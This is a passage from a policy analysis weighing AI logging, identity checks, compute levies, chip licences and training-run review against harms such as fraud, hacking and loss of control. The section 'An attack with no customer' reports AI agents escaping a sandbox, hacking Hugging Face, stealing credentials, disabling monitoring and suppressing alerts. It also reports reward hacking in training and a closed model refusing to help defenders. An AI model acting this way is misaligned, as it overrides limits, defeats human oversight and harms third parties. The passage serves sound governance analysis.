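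The digital-rights group EFF expects the same from chatbot users if their conversations lack legal protection. The evidence makes this plausible but doesn't show how large the effect would be. More than a billion people a week were using OpenAI's models in late 2026, despite wide coverage of the copyright case, so few seem to have stopped altogether. Users may still avoid particular subjects, which user counts don't measure.

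### Ways to record less

Developers can learn about misuse without staff reading individual conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for private information, so analysts see what many people are doing but not who they are.

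Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that wrote spam for search engines and whose requests looked harmless one at a time. It is much less useful against a lone misuser. If the smallest group allowed were 50 people, one person planning a poisoning would not appear in the results, though a network of 24,000 accounts would stand out. To ban the spammers, staff also have to trace a group back to its accounts, which ends the anonymity of everyone in it. Clio hides conversations only from analysts. The developer still has the originals, so a court can demand them.

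Deleting logs quickly protects users from courts and hackers as well as from staff. But if OpenAI had deleted all its logs after 30 days, it would have lost most of the early requests in the Iranian influence campaign long before it announced its bans.

A zero-retention contract goes further, because the provider keeps neither the request nor the answer. Filters can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later connect several requests that each looked innocent unless the customer has kept its own logs. Providers have mostly offered these contracts to approved businesses, which limits the risk but leaves ordinary users without the option.

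For identity checks, a bank or government office could examine a passport once and issue a digital token that confirms a single fact, such as that the holder is an adult. Cryptography can prevent the chatbot company from learning the holder's name and the issuer from learning where the holder used the token. The token can also produce a fixed code for each service, so a banned user can't simply open another account there.

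Because the code differs between services, developers couldn't tell that one person was splitting a fraud between ChatGPT and Claude. Police who obtained the account records would find a code instead of a name. A criminal could also pay an honest person for the use of a token.

Cloud providers can count chip-hours without reading anything their customers run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later report its training run, and inspectors would test whether the fingerprints matched the report. The model and its data would stay hidden from the cloud provider, though inspectors would need to repeat parts of the training in a place that both sides trusted. The method could expose a secret training run, but it would not detect someone using a finished model to commit fraud.

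### Limits on collection and limits on use

Civil-liberties groups object to identity rules because some people need to ask questions anonymously. A teenager who asks about being gay, or an employee who asks how to report a crime by their boss, has good reason not to show ID. US law gives this objection some support. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets in 1995, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. An identity rule covering every chatbot user would affect far more lawful speech than the Texas law, so it would be harder to defend.

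Others reply that the companies already hold most of this data. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations before the newspapers asked for any, and it has every subscriber's payment details. On this view, users would gain more from rules on who can open the records. These could require police to get a warrant, forbid companies from reusing identity documents and make them warn users about demands for their data. OpenAI (2026) already promises to notify users about civil requests where it legally can. Burt (2026) reports in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* that in October 2026 ten leading developers promised the UK's data protection regulator that they would improve their practices.

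Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants conversations with AI to be legally privileged, like those with doctors and lawyers. Privilege would have kept Heppner's chats from prosecutors, but it wouldn't stop hackers or the developer's own reviewers from reading them. It wouldn't have to protect people who are planning violence, since attorney-client privilege excludes advice sought for a future crime.

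Some disclosures have been useful. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who allegedly told ChatGPT for months that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. If he had used a zero-retention account, OpenAI would have had no earlier chats to show how long he had been talking about the plan.

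The copyright case is the best evidence that limits on how records are used are not enough. OpenAI had promised users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a judge overrode that promise in a lawsuit that didn't involve them. She couldn't have made OpenAI produce conversations it had never stored. A law requiring every provider to keep full logs would remove the protection of not having chats stored for everyone, including the businesses that now pay for it. Lawmakers who want records for investigating misuse could instead require providers to keep only flagged conversations for a fixed time, and bar their use in unrelated lawsuits.

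## Which AI risks each strategy can reach

The loss of privacy from a usage log is justified only if the log helps prevent some harm, and it does nothing to prevent several of AI's harms. Faivre and Cen's table lists eight kinds of harm, why each falls on people who don't profit from it, and what makes it hard to measure. They made the table to judge taxes, so it doesn't cover whether anyone can identify the person responsible or whether detection would change that person's behaviour. It also omits rivalry between states.

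### Power and water

Of the harms in the table, data centres' demand for power is the best suited to a levy. A data centre's demand rises almost in proportion to its computing, the utility knows which company holds the account, and a higher price gives that company a reason to use less. Faivre and Cen cite an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

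They count the difficulty of separating AI from other cloud computing as a measurement problem, but it hardly matters for this harm, since all computing strains the grid. Their other concern, that the damage depends on location, is more serious. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than other methods. Suppose a site could cut its power use by 10 megawatts by evaporating 1.5 billion litres a year. Under a levy of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, doing so would save it about $2.6 million a year in tax, whether it was beside a large river or in a desert. A government that taxes power in dry places should therefore charge for water too.

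The levy could also add to electronic waste if it led operators to discard old chips sooner. Faivre and Cen warn against charging data centres for emissions already covered by a carbon tax on power stations.

### Jobs and the tax base

The evidence on job losses is mixed. Faivre and Cen report that researchers and industry leaders increasingly see skilled entry-level jobs as exposed. But they note in a table that displacement is hard to tell apart from ordinary productivity growth, and that the effects vary between occupations and over time.

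A job lost to AI doesn't automatically justify a corrective tax, since, as Faivre and Cen accept, replacing workers is not in itself an external cost. They point to wider effects, such as skills losing value in many occupations at once, weaker consumer spending and lower tax revenue.

The loss of revenue may be smaller than their table implies. In the earlier example of a $60,000 worker replaced by $6,000 of AI, the federal government would lose about $14,200 in payroll and income tax. It would recover about $12,300 through corporate tax on the company's savings, leaving a gap of about $1,900 before unemployment benefits. The gap would be much wider if the company passed its savings on to customers. Payroll taxes also fund pensions and health care for older people, so those programmes could run short even if total revenue held up.

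Job losses don't rise reliably with compute. An accountant who uses an AI assistant and a firm that has dismissed its accountant may use the same number of tokens. Usage logs could help distinguish the two cases because they record whether someone asked a model to check a draft or handed over the whole task. In early 2025, Anthropic classed 43 percent of the Claude conversations it analyzed as automation and 57 percent as help for someone still doing the work. A statistics office could compare such totals with payroll records for each occupation without seeing any names.

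A tax office couldn't use logs of AI use to work out how much to charge a company for replacing workers, because a thousand automated invoices might replace a clerk at one company and clear a backlog at another. Detection wouldn't deter companies from replacing workers with software either, because doing so is legal.

Writers and artists also complain that developers trained models on their work without paying them. Training on copied novels takes the same compute as training on licensed ones, so a tax on compute alone would be the same for both. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for developers that pay creators or disclose their sources. They note that the details matter, since a credit based on the total paid would encourage a few large deals, while one based on the number of people paid would encourage many tiny payments. Either way, an auditor would have to inspect the training data,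 which is a form of monitoring.

### Discrimination and privacy loss

A biased hiring program can run on a laptop, so the harm hardly depends on compute. The responsible employer is easy to find, but the bias is harder to prove because each rejection can look reasonable until someone compares many of them.

Suppose a hiring program accepts 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women. The women's acceptance rate, 20 percent, is two thirds of the men's, 30 percent. Under US guidelines adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths was a warning sign of discrimination. An investigator could calculate the ratio from a log of the program's decisions only if someone had also recorded each applicant's sex, so checking for discrimination may require more personal data than the hiring did.

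Faivre and Cen's objection to pricing violations of people's rights is sound for discrimination but weaker for data breaches, where the expected harm grows with the number of records a company stores. A charge of 10 cents a year for each stored passport scan would cost a company with 300 million scans $30 million a year. A company that deleted each scan after a day would pay almost nothing. The charge wouldn't stop a developer from training on personal data or a reviewer from reading private chats, so those practices would still need rules and inspections.

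### Fraud and false content

Fraud and influence campaigns need too little compute for a levy to deter them, but developers can at least close the accounts used to run them. Faivre and Cen describe the harm from false content as hard to attribute to specific outputs. That is true of a general loss of trust, but less so of a campaign whose drafts are in a developer's logs.

The same entry in their table covers models' unintended errors (hallucinations) and counts the time people spend checking answers as a social cost. Much of that cost isn't external. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's citations is dealing with a defect in a product the lawyer chose. The cost becomes external when the lawyer doesn't check and a judge has to search for cases that don't exist. Identity checks and misuse filters don't help, because the lawyer meant no harm. Courts have instead fined lawyers for false citations.

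### Hacking and biological weapons

Hacking depends on compute more than fraud does, because an attacker with more compute can make more attempts and run more agents. But the first success may be cheap. If each attempt uses $5 of compute and one in ten succeeds, a break-in costs $50 on average, and a 100 percent tax would raise that only to $100. A developer can do more by cutting off the attacker's account, at least until the attacker switches to an open-weight model. Perrigo (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy of such a model after its release.

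Biological misuse may need even less compute, since a few pages of correct advice could be enough. Neither strategy can reach someone who runs a model on private hardware, but that person still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence, which amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for DNA instead of AI inputs.

Faivre and Cen call the expected harm from catastrophes inherently speculative, and simple arithmetic supports this. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance that releasing a model causes $1 trillion of damage is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If it were 1 in 10,000, the corrective charge would be $100 million, which is a 48 percent tax on a training run that costs $208 million. If it were 1 in a million, the charge would be $1 million, or about half a percent.

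They also argue that a tax should fall early in the supply chain when harm is hard to reverse, as when powerful models are released without restrictions or safeguards. This is a good reason to act early, but a developer that has paid the tax can still release the model. A compulsory test could prevent the release. Perrigo reports that in July 2026 Amodei called for the government to test all models above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release.

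### Rivalry between states

A corrective tax is poorly suited to military rivalry, because each government worries about how its capacity compares with its rival's. If two rivals each taxed compute enough to cut their use by a tenth, their relative capacity wouldn't change, and if only one did, it would fall behind.

Chip licences are a better tool than misuse detection for limiting military AI, because compute limits how many models an army can train and run. Misuse detection can catch state hackers who use a foreign developer's service, but an army that runs its own model on its own chips has no outside provider to report it. If rival states wanted to agree on limits, they would need to count each other's chips, and some of the location checks designed for export controls could help.

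### An attack with no customer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' hacking ability. They had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff hadn't directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days.

According to OpenAI's technical report, described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded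 four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Identity checks on customers couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because no customer was involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a research model available only inside the company. A levy wouldn't have helped either. If the agents had kept 1,000 chips busy for 13 hours, an electricity levy of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would have come to about $550, the same as if the chips had been working on a mathematical proof. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and a tax on compute gives a developer no particular reason to correct that.

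Monitoring can reach this kind of attack only if it covers what developers do with their own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that built them, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use can be riskier than public use. Companies often give their researchers versions of a model that comply with any request. They may also let a model change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which they would never let a customer's chatbot do.

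The warnings in May and June showed that keeping a log isn't enough. Someone also needs the authority to stop a test, and the agents must not be able to reach the monitoring system. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI itself reported the same month that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

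Internal monitoring intrudes less on privacy than monitoring customers does. Most of the records concern software working on the company's own systems, so reviewers can read them without opening the public's conversations. The records do contain trade secrets and employees' instructions, which is a reason to limit who else sees them. Filters aimed at customers hindered the defence against the intrusion. Perrigo reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help.

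The law on internal use is incomplete. Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries. But neither law defines how extensive that use must be before some duties apply, and neither provides for independent verification. A federal bill they examined would give regulators power over a system only once its developer released it.

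*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use as an open question. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points to an exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption matters here because OpenAI's agents were being tested. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still apply to models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

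California sued OpenAI in November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports.

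The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it calls risky. Such an order would penalize carelessness, which a tax on compute can't do, but it would come after the harm and depend on the state learning what happened. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Regular reports would make officials less dependent on subpoenas.

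### Slowing everyone or reviewing a few

AI developers may take risks partly because their rivals are close behind. A government could slow all developers with a tax on compute, or review particular training runs and stop the dangerous ones.

A levy on AI inputs doesn't require anyone to decide which training runs are dangerous. Paying it doesn't make a company fall behind its competitors, since they pay too. The levy also covers the experiments done to develop a model, which a review of the final training run would miss.

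But the rate would have to be enormous. If developers have a fixed budget for compute, a tax of t on each dollar reduces what they can buy to 1 ÷ (1 + t) of the previous amount. Cutting it by half would take a 100 percent tax. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, developers would make up the loss in

ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years,

which is less than five months. To delay them further, the government would have to keep raising the rate. The tax would also double the price of compute for every other use, unless the law made exemptions. The richest developers could best afford it, so the race might have fewer companies in it without being any safer.

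In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty under which any training run above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would leave most users of compute alone. It would also give developers a reason to be careful, whereas careful and careless developers would pay the same levy.

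The burden depends on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues survey proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At the earlier rental price, a run costs about $2,100 at the lowest threshold and $21 million at the highest, so the lowest could apply to a student project.

Review also depends on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Whether doubtful runs continue may therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. They will continue if regulators must prove danger but stop if developers must prove safety, which today could mean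 stopping most of the largest runs.

A pause in one country could also let a rival elsewhere catch up, which is one reason for a treaty. Since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, reviewers would have to inspect the sandbox before anyone measured the model's capabilities. Review is still better suited than a levy to addressing loss of control. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records in May could have asked why its models were reaching the internet, while a tax office would have seen only an increase in taxable computing.

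The table compares the main instruments, with "levy" covering taxes on power, compute and tokens unless it states otherwise.

| Harm | Levy | Chip licence | Identity checks | Logs and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water costs | Good fit, if rates reflect local conditions | Little effect | No effect | Meters are enough |
| Job loss and lost tax revenue | Some revenue, few jobs saved | Little effect | No effect | Can measure automation but not price it |
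| Hacking | Little effect | Limits large operations | Useful for the most capable models | Useful until attackers switch to open-weight models |
| Biological misuse | Little effect | Little effect | Useful, including at DNA suppliers | Useful until misusers switch to open-weight models |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Little effect | Little effect | Make new accounts more expensive | Useful on developers' own services |
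| Discrimination | Poor fit | No effect | No effect | Useful, if logs cover decisions and groups |
| Privacy loss | Possible for stored records | No effect | Can add to the harm | Can add to the harm |
| Rivalry between states | Can backfire if only one side pays | Best fit, despite smuggling | Needed to enforce licences | Can catch some state hackers |
| Race between developers | Short delay, even at a very high rate | Slows countries that can't buy chips | Can find developers that rent chips | Can stop particular training runs |
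| Loss of control | Little effect | Little effect | No effect on internal use | Useful only if they cover internal use |
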